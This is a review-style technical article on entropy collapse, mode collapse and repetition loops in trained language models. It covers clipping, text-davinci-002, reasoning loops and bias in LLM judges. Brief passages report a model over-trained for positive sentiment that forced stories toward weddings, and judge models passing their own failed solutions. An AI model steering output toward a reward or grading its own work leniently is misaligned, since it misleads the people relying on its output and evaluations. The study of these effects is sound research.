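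This criticism applies to the batch-wide shortcut, not the original rule. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, calculated the covariance over the full vocabulary and compared saved versions of models from 11 training runs. The covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals, and predicted the size of the change with a median error of 12.7%. Because the formula takes the change in scores as given, this mainly confirms that the approximation is accurate and doesn't establish what caused the scores to change.

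### Does accuracy come at the cost of entropy?

Cui and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and programming tasks, without a KL penalty or any other method of keeping entropy up. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance over 2,400 training steps came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

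They found that performance R followed entropy H closely within each run:

R = −a e^H + b.

Here a and b are constants fitted to the model and its training data. Since e^H is the effective number of options per token, performance rises linearly as this number falls. At zero entropy only one option remains, and performance reaches a ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference to the curve.

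The curve relating entropy to accuracy does not establish that a model gains accuracy by losing entropy, because two quantities that both change quickly at first and then level off will often fit a smooth curve even if neither affects the other. Testing this requires changing one and measuring the other. When Cui and colleagues kept entropy up by restraining high-covariance tokens, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. They acknowledge that the curve may not be universal, and they saw no clear relationship between the entropy level they imposed and performance.

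Jin and colleagues tested the trade-off between entropy and accuracy more directly. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an entropy of 0.37 nats. They added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below that level during training. Entropy dipped early, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting value while accuracy continued to rise. The table compares this run with others from the same study. Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

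| Training | Entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Negative advantages only | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The last two models differ about sixtyfold in entropy but by less than half a percentage point in accuracy, so most of the improvement over the base model evidently doesn't require entropy to collapse. The correlation between entropy and average accuracy across training also varied by task. It was 0.42 on one mathematics competition, slightly negative on two other mathematics tests, and −0.89 on a programming test, although the model had trained only on mathematics.

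Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 when they compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. At both sizes, the methods' ranking by entropy differed from their ranking by accuracy. GTPO, a variant of GRPO designed to limit increases in entropy, brought entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. It still raised single-answer accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger. Each method had only one training run, so small differences in the rankings could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain gains as large as GTPO's.

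GTPO training reduced coverage, the share of problems a model solves within 64 attempts. Coverage fell from 92.8% to 85.6% for the smaller model and from 94.8% to 89.6% for the larger one. Yu and colleagues also grouped correct solutions by strategy. Every trained model they could assess had a smaller effective number of strategies than its base model, and the two GTPO models lost the most, keeping about 85%. Low entropy therefore seems to make a model lose some of its alternative solutions without necessarily making its typical answer worse.

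Average entropy may fall partly because the model gets more answers right, even if its answers don't become less varied. Yu and colleagues found that wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones in all 12 trained models, including when they compared answers to the same questions. If right answers average 0.3 nats per token and wrong ones 0.6, a model that goes from 40% to 80% correct will see its overall average fall from 0.48 to 0.36, even though the average for each kind of answer stays the same. This can't account for a fall to nearly zero, but it is one reason why entropy falls as accuracy rises early in training.

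### Collapse and overconfidence

A model with very low entropy gives a high probability to whatever it writes, including its mistakes. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. After GRPO, both probabilities rose and the gap between them narrowed, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right.

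They also varied entropy deliberately, which gives better evidence than a correlation within one run. An entropy penalty made both the collapse and the overconfidence worse. An entropy bonus reduced both, and a larger bonus reduced them further.

Part of the link, however, is true by definition. When a model samples from its own distribution, the average surprise of its tokens is its entropy, so the average log-probability of its answers has to rise as entropy falls. The narrower gap between right and wrong answers is more informative, but it may also be partly due to both log-probabilities approaching zero, which leaves less room for a difference between them. Measuring how often a right answer receives a higher probability than a wrong one would avoid this problem.

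The entropy comparisons by Yu and colleagues suggest that entropy still distinguishes wrong answers from right ones after moderate collapse. On the same questions, wrong answers had clearly higher entropy than right ones in 10 of their 12 trained models. The two exceptions were the GTPO models, whose entropy had fallen closest to zero.

This kind of overconfidence doesn't require a preference for certainty. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so a right answer given with a probability of 0.6 receives the same reward as one given with a probability of 0.99. Each further reward still raises the probability of the sampled tokens. GRPO with a correctness reward doesn't reward certainty directly, though some other training methods do.

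### How clipping lowers entropy

The covariance rule describes updates without clipping. Most algorithms make several updates with each batch of answers, so clipping can take effect after the first. The usual setting of 0.2 stops the push on a rewarded token once its probability ratio rises above 1.2, and on a penalised token once the ratio falls below 0.8.

The limits affect likely and rare tokens differently, although they look symmetrical. A token with a probability of 0.95 can never hit the upper limit, because it can rise by only about 5% before reaching 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 hits it at 0.012. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events in the first ten steps of GRPO training and found that most involved low-probability tokens.

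In the three-token example, rewarding the first token raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.79, which is within the limit, and entropy still falls to 0.64 nats. Rewarding the third token would raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.15 and entropy to 0.88, but if clipping stops the probability at 0.12, entropy rises only to 0.83. The upper limit has therefore removed part of the increase in entropy. Penalising the third token would lower its probability to 0.06 and entropy to 0.73, but if the lower limit stops the probability at 0.08, entropy falls only to 0.77.

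Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. They split the change in entropy into three parts, caused by the rewards, the lower limit and the upper limit. If each answer's reward is random and unrelated to its content, positive and negative advantages balance, so the rewards' part averages to zero and any remaining first-order change comes from clipping. They showed that where one token dominates the distribution, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, compared with an update without limits. The proof assumes that every token has a separate score in each context, that there was a single small preceding update, and that the token sampled for that update was the dominant one.

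How probable the top token must be depends on the step size, the clipping limits and the vocabulary size. For small steps and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the formula requires a probability of nearly 99%. Pretrained models often meet this requirement. When Park and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems, the top token had a probability of at least 99% in 63% of contexts before reinforcement learning and in 86% after 360 steps. In Llama3-70B-Instruct, the figure before reinforcement learning was 50%. The theorem therefore covers a large share of contexts. It leaves out those where probability is spread over several tokens, which account for most of the entropy, so experiments are needed to determine whether clipping lowers entropy overall.

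### Training on random rewards

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the same kind of problems but decided each reward by a simulated coin flip. With both clipping limits at the usual 0.2, entropy fell. Loosening the upper limit raised entropy and loosening the lower limit reduced it, as the theorem predicts. When they removed the upper limit and kept the lower one, entropy rose during training. The results were averages over three runs.

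They then checked several other explanations:

- Entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models, so the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen.
- It fell when the chance of a reward was 30% or 70%, and when the rewards came from a bell curve.
- The two limits still had opposite effects when a small KL penalty held the model near its starting point.

The most revealing control was a Qwen model of the same design but with random weights. Its next-token distributions were close to uniform. Clipping hardly ever happened at the usual setting, so Park and colleagues tightened the clipping limits to 0.02. Entropy still varied by less than 0.0001 over 30 passes through the training data. Clipping lowers entropy only if the distribution is already peaked, and pretraining makes it peaked.

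Park and colleagues also tested whether the result depends on the simplified mathematics. They copied a partly trained 3-billion-parameter model, together with the internal state of its optimiser, and gave each copy the same second update under different clipping rules, this time with real rewards. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats in that update, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. The directions of these changes matched the theorem, even in a real network with shared parameters. The upper limit had the stronger effect, which explains why the usual symmetrical setting lowers entropy overall.

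Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in full training runs with real rewards. Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 left Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy of 0.54 nats instead of 0.018. More updates per batch made entropy fall faster under the usual limits but rise faster under the higher upper limit.

Clipping isn't the only cause of collapse. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit and kept the lower one, entropy fell under real rewards, although it had risen under random ones with the same settings. Xu and colleagues also trained a version of GRPO that makes only one update per batch, which leaves nothing to clip, and its entropy fell almost as it had in the ordinary version. Jin and colleagues also used a single update per batch but reported a much smaller fall, to 0.12 nats. The two studies used the same base model and training problems, but Xu and colleagues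 used a higher learning rate for their one-update runs, which may explain the difference.

Removing the upper limit also raised coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, from 53.5% to 58.5% in three runs per setting with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Average accuracy barely changed (38.0% against 38.2%). The gain in coverage came from the competition problems. On an easier test, the average fell slightly, and results varied widely between runs.

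### What random rewards imply about motives

In the random-reward runs, entropy fell because clipping cancelled more of the updates that would have raised it than of those that would have lowered it. A natural explanation for entropy collapse is that the model learned to favour predictable answers because they brought more reward, but that can't be the cause here. Predictable answers received no more reward on average than surprising ones, and right answers received no more than wrong ones.

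The direction of the entropy change also depends on the clipping setting. With the same starting model, problems and coin-flip rewards, entropy falls when both clipping limits are in place and rises when the upper one is removed. If the fall were a sign that the model prefers predictability, the rise would, by the same reasoning, be a sign that it prefers surprise. The clipping rule explains both results without assuming either preference.

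The random rewards also did not favour choices that make later text easier to predict. Clipping acts on the probability of each token in its own context, regardless of the entropy of the text that follows. It makes each distribution more peaked, which favours tokens that were already likely, even when a less likely token would lead to more predictable text.

Experiments with random rewards provide limited evidence about the effects of real ones. When rewards depend on success, some tokens lead to better outcomes than others, so training could in principle teach a model something about the consequences of its choices. The random-reward experiments also used small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Even an accidental fall in entropy might leave a model with a detectable disposition to favour predictable outcomes. To detect it, researchers would need to offer models a choice between a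 predictable outcome and a better one. These experiments measured only entropy and performance on tests.

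## How to tell the two kinds of low entropy apart

Entropy near zero can mean that a model is stuck in a loop or that it has lost most of its alternative answers. Five other observations help distinguish degeneration in a base model from the collapse that follows reinforcement learning.

| | Degeneration in a base model | Collapse after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | A decoding rule that picks likely tokens, plus a learned tendency to copy | Updates that shift probability towards answers that were already likely |
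| Decoding rule needed | Usually greedy decoding, beam search or a low temperature | None, since it appears under pure sampling |
| Where the sameness appears | Within one text | Across separate answers to the same prompt |
| Raising the temperature | Usually ends the loops | Changes little until the text becomes incoherent |
| Altering the text partway through | Can end the loop by breaking the repeated pattern | The model often returns to the same ending |

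These are only tendencies. Tables and logs, for example, sometimes loop even under pure sampling. Supervised fine-tuning can also produce every sign in the right-hand column, although its updates work differently. So the signs can show that later training has narrowed a model, but not which kind of training did it. A dispute over an OpenAI model in 2022 and 2023 was about this problem.

### The text-davinci-002 case

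In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher Janus, then at the AI company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*. It described the behaviour of text-davinci-002, an instruction-following OpenAI model, which its original title attributed to RLHF. The term "mode collapse" was already used for the tendency of some image generators to produce only a few of the kinds of image they should.

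Janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" several times at temperature 1. It gave almost the same reply each time, saying that there is no one answer, and often assigned its tokens probabilities above 99%. The older base model davinci gave much more varied replies. Text-davinci-002 also kept ending an internet-forum story about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA the same way, with the narrator walking out almost as soon as the story began. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained it on many stories like that, which counts against Janus's first suspicion, that the model had learned a diplomatic template for controversial questions.

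Random numbers gave a clearer test. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the prompt changed text-davinci-002's most likely number, often to 33 or 42, and that number's probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. People are also bad at choosing random numbers, so the model might just have been imitating them. Janus therefore tried prompts in which the number came from a fair die, and text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, however, its numbers were more evenly distributed than davinci's, so it could still produce a wide distribution in the right context.

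At a temperature of 1.4, the model's replies to the question about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon became incoherent, but they followed the usual template until the first nonsensical token. If the model had just been behaving like a base model at a low temperature, as some readers suggested, raising the temperature should have restored the variety.

For example, suppose one token has a probability of 99%, nine sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%.

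| Temperature | Top token | Nine sensible alternatives | Nonsensical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| 1.9 | 39% | 10% | 51% |

As the temperature rises, each nonsensical token remains very unlikely, but there are so many of them that their combined probability overtakes that of the sensible alternatives before those become common. Temperature also can't change how the tokens rank by probability, and text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's.

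### Attractors

Janus then edited the model's replies partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. In one test, Janus replaced one word in the opening sentence. The model completed the new sentence grammatically and still ended by saying that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. In another, Janus inserted a sentence about people who naively mistake shadows for substance, and the final sentence was identical to the original. One edit did lead the model to conclude that bugs are probably real.

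Janus called these endings attractors, a term from dynamical systems theory for states that a system returns to after a disturbance. Janus hadn't found any in the base model, even at low temperatures. The edits were few and chosen by hand, so they show that the model could return to an ending but not how often it did.

Janus also said that the model behaved more like a coherent goal-directed agent than a simulator, which is a model that can continue a text in any way consistent with it. Janus wasn't yet sure how significant this was.

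### The correction and the failed replication

Janus soon added a correction saying that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and highly rated model samples. OpenAI did use RLHF to train the later text-davinci-003.

This weakens the comparison with a goal-directed agent. Janus had taken text-davinci-002's attractors as a hint that OpenAI had trained it on outcomes, by scoring finished texts, but the model had learned by imitating fixed texts. Finding an attractor therefore isn't enough to identify the training method. The case doesn't establish that imitation alone creates attractors, because some of the texts may have come from models that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and text-davinci-002 could have learned the attractors from them.

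In March 2023 another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated several of the tests on text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, and its answers didn't settle on 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's entropy wasn't consistently higher than the other models'. The lawyer story was also less unusual than it had seemed. At temperature 0.3, a character left in six of ten continuations from davinci, the base model, and three of the other four repeated the same few lines. So the base model could produce both the stock ending and ordinary degeneration from one prompt.

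According to the post, RLHF might preserve entropy better than fine-tuning because its KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting distribution. That protection is limited because the penalty is small when a model concentrates probability on outputs it already favoured. The post includes the caveat that its mathematical bound might be too loose to matter in practice.

Readers raised several objections:

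- Davinci was the wrong base model for the comparison. Both later models came from code-davinci-002. When the post added that model, there was no longer a prompt on which the base model had clearly the lowest entropy.
- Entropy over the next token can miss sameness between whole texts. One reader compared this to a chess game in which a player has many good moves that all lead to the same result.
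- The same reader found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than text-davinci-002's, although the random-number test had suggested the opposite.

The post's author replied that they hadn't aimed to show that mode collapse was wrong. They had also tried to compare whole texts by converting them to numerical representations of their meaning, but gave up because similar texts came out far apart.

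Janus's observations of text-davinci-002 still hold, but the claim that RLHF caused the behaviour does not. The replication shows that an RLHF model can avoid one particular collapse, but because it relied mostly on the distribution of a single token, it doesn't establish that RLHF preserves variety in general. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later measured both kinds of variety in a controlled set-up and reported that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect them differently.

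### More recent measurements

OpenAI's old models are now mainly of historical interest, and open models allow better comparisons. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) paired eight base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with their official instruction-tuned versions, which avoids comparisons with the wrong base. When the models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", the instruction-tuned versions had much lower entropy over the meanings of their stories. The larger instruction-tuned models generally had less variety than the smaller ones, except with one method of sampling from Llama.

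Different models lose variety at different stages of training. In the Instruct version of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues attributed a 38% loss of the base model's variety of meaning to supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, removed a further 23%, and reinforcement learning removed only 5%. The pattern depended on the task, and on grade-school mathematics reinforcement learning alone removed 37%.

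Some variety is lost because the model gives fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again using only correct answers. About 83% of the drop remained on tasks with checkable instructions, such as a required format, but only 38% remained on a set of basic programming problems. A fall in variety is better evidence of collapse when it also appears among the correct answers.

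### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues derived their branching factor by treating generation as a path through a tree, where each token selects a branch. A regular tree with B branches at each of N steps has B^N endpoints. Setting this equal to e^H, the effective number of answers for a total entropy of H nats, gives

B = e^(H/N).

They observed a fall in branching factor from 12 to 1.2 at the start of some answers. Over five tokens, this reduces the number of effective continuations from about 249,000 to about 2.5.

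This helps explain why aligned models are less affected by changes in the decoding rule. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 models on science and mathematics questions, using nucleus sampling at temperature 0.6 and pure sampling at temperature 1. With pure sampling, the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter base model fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while that of the instruction-tuned model fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The difference was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter models: the base model lost 17 points and the instruction-tuned model lost 12.5.

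They also followed one model through several stages of training on a story-writing task. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then lowered it to 2.17. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for about 90% of the total fall. The stage responsible for most of the fall can vary between models. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning caused the larger reduction at 7 billion parameters, but DPO did at 13 billion.

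Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment training mostly steers a model towards low-entropy paths that already exist in the base model. They base this on their nudging test, in which a few words from a small aligned model were enough to lower a larger base model's branching factor. An opening such as "Sure" may be enough to make a base model predict a conventional assistant's answer.

However, the test doesn't show that alignment training only steers the model. The aligned model chose the words, so it may have passed on some of its own narrowness. Steering also doesn't readily explain why text-davinci-002 favoured 97 when the base models leaned slightly towards 42.

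### Reasoning models that loop

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and sometimes they repeat part of it until they reach the output limit. This repetition looks like degeneration in a base model, even though reasoning models have had extensive training beyond next-token prediction on ordinary text.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems to provoke these loops, with 100 for each of seven tasks. The tasks include long division, square roots to many decimal places, path planning and logical paradoxes. They distinguished numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences of reasoning.

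| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B-base | Base | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |

Numerical loops are about as common in the base models as in the reasoning models, so reasoning training probably isn't their main cause. Long decimal expansions often contain repeated digits, giving the model a pattern to copy. Some numerical loops persisted at temperature 1. Statement loops are much more common in the reasoning models. These problems provoke loops unusually often, though. On a standard mathematics competition, none of the models in the table looped on more than 7% of problems.

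Statement loops begin before the wording repeats. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of a looping answer into 200 clusters according to the model's internal activity, and found that the model was already cycling through the same few clusters while its sentences still differed. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent just before the exact repetition began. The model's next-token entropy tends to be high at these words, and it fell towards zero only when the loop took hold. The low entropy in these cases was therefore a consequence of the loop and can't have started it.

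A difficult step can start a loop of repeated text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested models on competition mathematics problems. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose written reasoning it had learned to imitate. The smaller model looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the text the smaller model had written just before one loop, QwQ-32B continued without looping.

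Their explanation depends on how log loss treats options that a model can't tell apart. Suppose that in the training data, the next step is the correct one 70% of the time and a return to the start 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four wrong ones, it minimises its log loss by giving each of the five a probability of 14%. Returning to the start still has a probability of 30%, so greedy decoding picks it every time.

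The model gives the safe option, going back, exactly the probability it had in the training data, though Pipis and colleagues call this behaviour "risk aversion". The loop appears only because the decoding rule always picks the most likely option.

They reproduced the effect by training a small transformer to find its way through graphs with five branches. Under greedy decoding, it reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. In a version whose training examples also explored wrong branches, raising the temperature to 1 ended most of the looping. The model's routes were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's because it hadn't learned the difficult step.

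The graph experiment also showed how a loop can strengthen. When the researchers replaced one training example in a thousand with a looping one, the model's probability of going back rose towards 1 as a loop continued, the same self-reinforcement that occurs in base models. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

A statement loop in a reasoning model therefore seems to have several causes. Training on reasoning that includes reflection teaches the model to go back to earlier steps often. When it reaches a step it hasn't learned, going back becomes the most likely move, and at a low temperature the model chooses that move repeatedly. Copying from the context then makes the loop hard to leave. Neither study isolated the effect of reinforcement learning, and many of the worst affected models had learned from another model's written answers instead.

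The studies disagree about which models are most likely to loop. Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models and those trained to imitate another model looped more, while Duan and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size or with this kind of training. The two studies used different problems and decoding settings, which could explain the disagreement.

### Does returning to an attractor show that a model is aiming at it?

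A ball pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom from almost any starting point. At each moment it responds only to the slope beneath it, and it has no goal of reaching the bottom. If friction and gravity halve its distance from the centre every second, a ball displaced by 8 centimetres will be 4 centimetres away after one second, 2 after two and 1 after three.

*A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured this kind of contraction in language models that produce a whole text by gradually refining random noise. As the text became repetitive, small disturbances to the model's internal state shrank from one step to the next. These models work differently from those that write one token at a time, but the result shows that a purely local rule can make text repetitive.

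A similar pull appears when models paraphrase their own paraphrases. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the text tends to alternate between two versions, and scores the strength of this alternation at 0.77. When the researchers altered 5% of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score to 0.73, random insertions and deletions to 0.66, and swapping words to 0.62. The alternation persisted despite the edits, although it is hard to see what goal it could serve.

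Text-davinci-002's return to its stock ending has an equally simple explanation. Suppose a model gives that ending a probability of 95% after any discussion of whether something is real. Most edits to the discussion will leave the ending unchanged, even if nothing in the model compares endings.

A return to low entropy is even weaker evidence, because base models also returned to low entropy after Yang and colleagues replaced the models' text with random tokens. Only a return to a particular ending suggests an attractor, and even that is hard to establish. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) warns that claims about which starting points lead to an attractor are fragile in language models, because researchers observe sampled text instead of the state that produces it.

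A better test of whether a language model aims at the ending is to find a context in which the usual next step leads away from it, and check whether the model takes an unusual step to get there. Similarly, a ball won't climb over a ridge to reach a deeper hollow on the other side, but a system that aims at the hollow might.

One anecdote comes close to this. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, told Janus about a model that the company had accidentally trained too hard to produce positive text. Whatever story it received, it ended up describing a wedding party. Usually it made a plausible transition, but at least once it ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. This looks more like finding another way to reach a goal than passively drifting into a wedding scene. But training could also have reinforced section breaks as a habit because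 texts containing them had earned high scores. According to Christiano, OpenAI didn't investigate further. Even if the model had a goal, the reward was for positive sentiment, so the goal was likely a happy story rather than a predictable one.

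## What would count as a preference for predictable behaviour

A model like the one that kept writing wedding parties prefers predictable behaviour only if the predictability itself influences its choices. A commuter's choice of train illustrates three weaker things that are easy to mistake for such a preference.

| | Commuter | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable output | Takes the 8:05 every day because it is the only train | Gives nearly the same answer in every sample |
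| A favourable rating | Gives punctual train companies high marks in a survey | Scores unsurprising text highly when acting as a judge |
| Predictability as a means | Takes a slow but punctual train to be on time for meetings | Uses a standard file format because another program has to read the file |
| Predictability for its own sake | Takes the slow, punctual train even when arrival time doesn't matter | Picks a predictable option that brings no other benefit and makes it do worse at its task |

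Only the last row describes a preference for predictable behaviour in the full sense. Repetition loops and entropy collapse are evidence of predictable output. A model that values predictability only as a means should give it up once it stops helping.

### Predictable to whom?

Text can be predictable to the model that wrote it, to another model used as a reference, or to a human reader, and text that is predictable to one may not be predictable to the others. For example, a model can predict every character of a long password it has memorised, even though the password looks random to a reader.

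Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured predictability from two of these viewpoints. They generated short stories with the base model and each later training stage of two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. For an outsider's view, they measured how surprising the stories were to the other family's base model. For the family's own view, they measured how much more surprising the stories were to its fully trained model than to its base model, so a negative result means that training had made the story more familiar.

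OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising to the outside model after supervised fine-tuning than before it. After direct preference optimisation they were only 7.0% less surprising than before fine-tuning, so this second step made them slightly harder for the outside model to predict. Over the same step, the measure based on OLMo-2's own models went from −0.12 to −0.57 nats per token, so the stories became much more predictable to its trained model. Anyone claiming that training made the stories more predictable therefore has to specify which model is predicting them.

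A definition of a preference for predictable behaviour also has to specify what is being predicted. A thermostat switches the heating on and off at irregular times to keep a room's temperature steady and therefore predictable. A model could likewise produce varied text to get predictable replies.

### The dark-room problem

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued over a similar definition. Under the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to keep surprise low, where surprise measures how improbable their sensations are. Critics object that a creature that did this would find a dark, empty room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present the dispute as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

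Friston's answer distinguishes H(s), the entropy of a creature's sensations, from H(s|m), their average surprise under the creature's model of the world, m. Suppose a dark room always looks the same and a street shows one of four equally likely sights. The room has zero entropy and the street has ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If the creature's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the rest equally among the four sights, its average surprise is 4.61 nats in the room and 1.40 in the street, so it leaves the room. Friston adds that some animals do live in caves, and that they have evolved to expect darkness.

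Thornton worried that this makes the principle true by definition. If surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, the creature should stay in the dark, but if any model is allowed, almost any behaviour can count as avoiding surprise. Clark also thought the account might be "a little bit too accommodating", since it fits a huge range of ways of life. Friston accepted the tautology and compared it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive.

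A later defence, *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, includes an aversion to dehydration among the "prior beliefs" that determine what surprises an animal. On this account, a thirsty animal that leaves a dark room to find water is reducing its surprise. Another defence, *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, calls such expectations prior preferences. But if whatever an animal wants is built into its model, every animal that pursues its goals prefers predictability, even one that seeks out novelty.

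A useful definition has to specify the predictor before anyone looks at the choices. This is easier with a language model than with an animal because researchers can read the model's next-token probabilities directly.

Friston's reply also works less well for language models because they adapt quickly to their context. An animal with fixed expectations keeps finding the dark room surprising, but a language model soon assigns high probability to a repeated sentence. Average surprise was about 2.5 nats per token for GPT-2 Large on human web text, but a typical token in Chen and Wang's long loops had a surprise of at most about 0.003 nats. At those rates, if starting a loop added 20 nats of surprise, the loop would offset them within about eight tokens. A language model whose only goal was to predict its own text would therefore have good reason to enter a loop and stay there. A weaker preference,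 balanced against other goals, might not be enough to produce this behaviour.

### Do model judges favour unsurprising text?

Developers often use one language model to grade another's output, so researchers can study how models rate predictable text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used a dataset of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's.

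Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judge models favour their own answers because those answers are easy for them to predict. They couldn't obtain GPT-4's probabilities, so they tested this on six open models. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six models favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. In most of the models, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer.

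Comparing judges with human voters only partly controls for quality. The less surprising answers may have had merits that the voters overlooked, or a style that the judges learned to reward for other reasons.

Later studies suggest that predictability explains only some of judges' choices. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had a judge model choose between answers to exam questions in English and Chinese. Its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer if the alternative was in Chinese.

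Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reduced the problem of quality by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. Within the quarter of outputs most predictable to each of nine open judges, the judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failed coding solutions as those of unrelated models. On simple instructions the ratio was 0.94, with no sign of self-preference. The estimates for less predictable outputs were too imprecise to be conclusive.

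Nik Khah and Bahreini provide the most direct comparison, because they tested the same models as writers and as judges. Each judge read 200 pairs of stories from the other model family, in both orders. They recorded the probability that the judge gave to each story being better, adjusted for length, and estimated how much the choice depended on which story was less surprising.

Training made the Zephyr models' stories about 24% less surprising to the outsider, but it didn't raise any judge's estimated preference for the less surprising story by even one percentage point. The study used only ten story prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about 5 points on the most unequal pairs. The wording of the question also mattered. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked for the "more creative" story, one trained judge chose a scrambled version over the original 87% of the time. All the judges passed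 this check when asked which story was "better".

Quality is still a problem here, because each pair contained stories from two different training stages. The less surprising story usually came from a more heavily trained writer, which might also have written better. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore tried to make one Zephyr model write pairs that differed only in predictability:

- Asking for an improbable story made no clear difference to how surprising it was.
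- Raising the temperature to 1.3 added 0.77 nats of surprise per token, but some stories stopped making sense. One described a river that was on the map and also hadn't existed for centuries.
- Choosing the more surprising of the model's ordinary stories gave a gap of only 0.18 nats. Two of the four they read scored 1 and 2 out of 5 for coherence.

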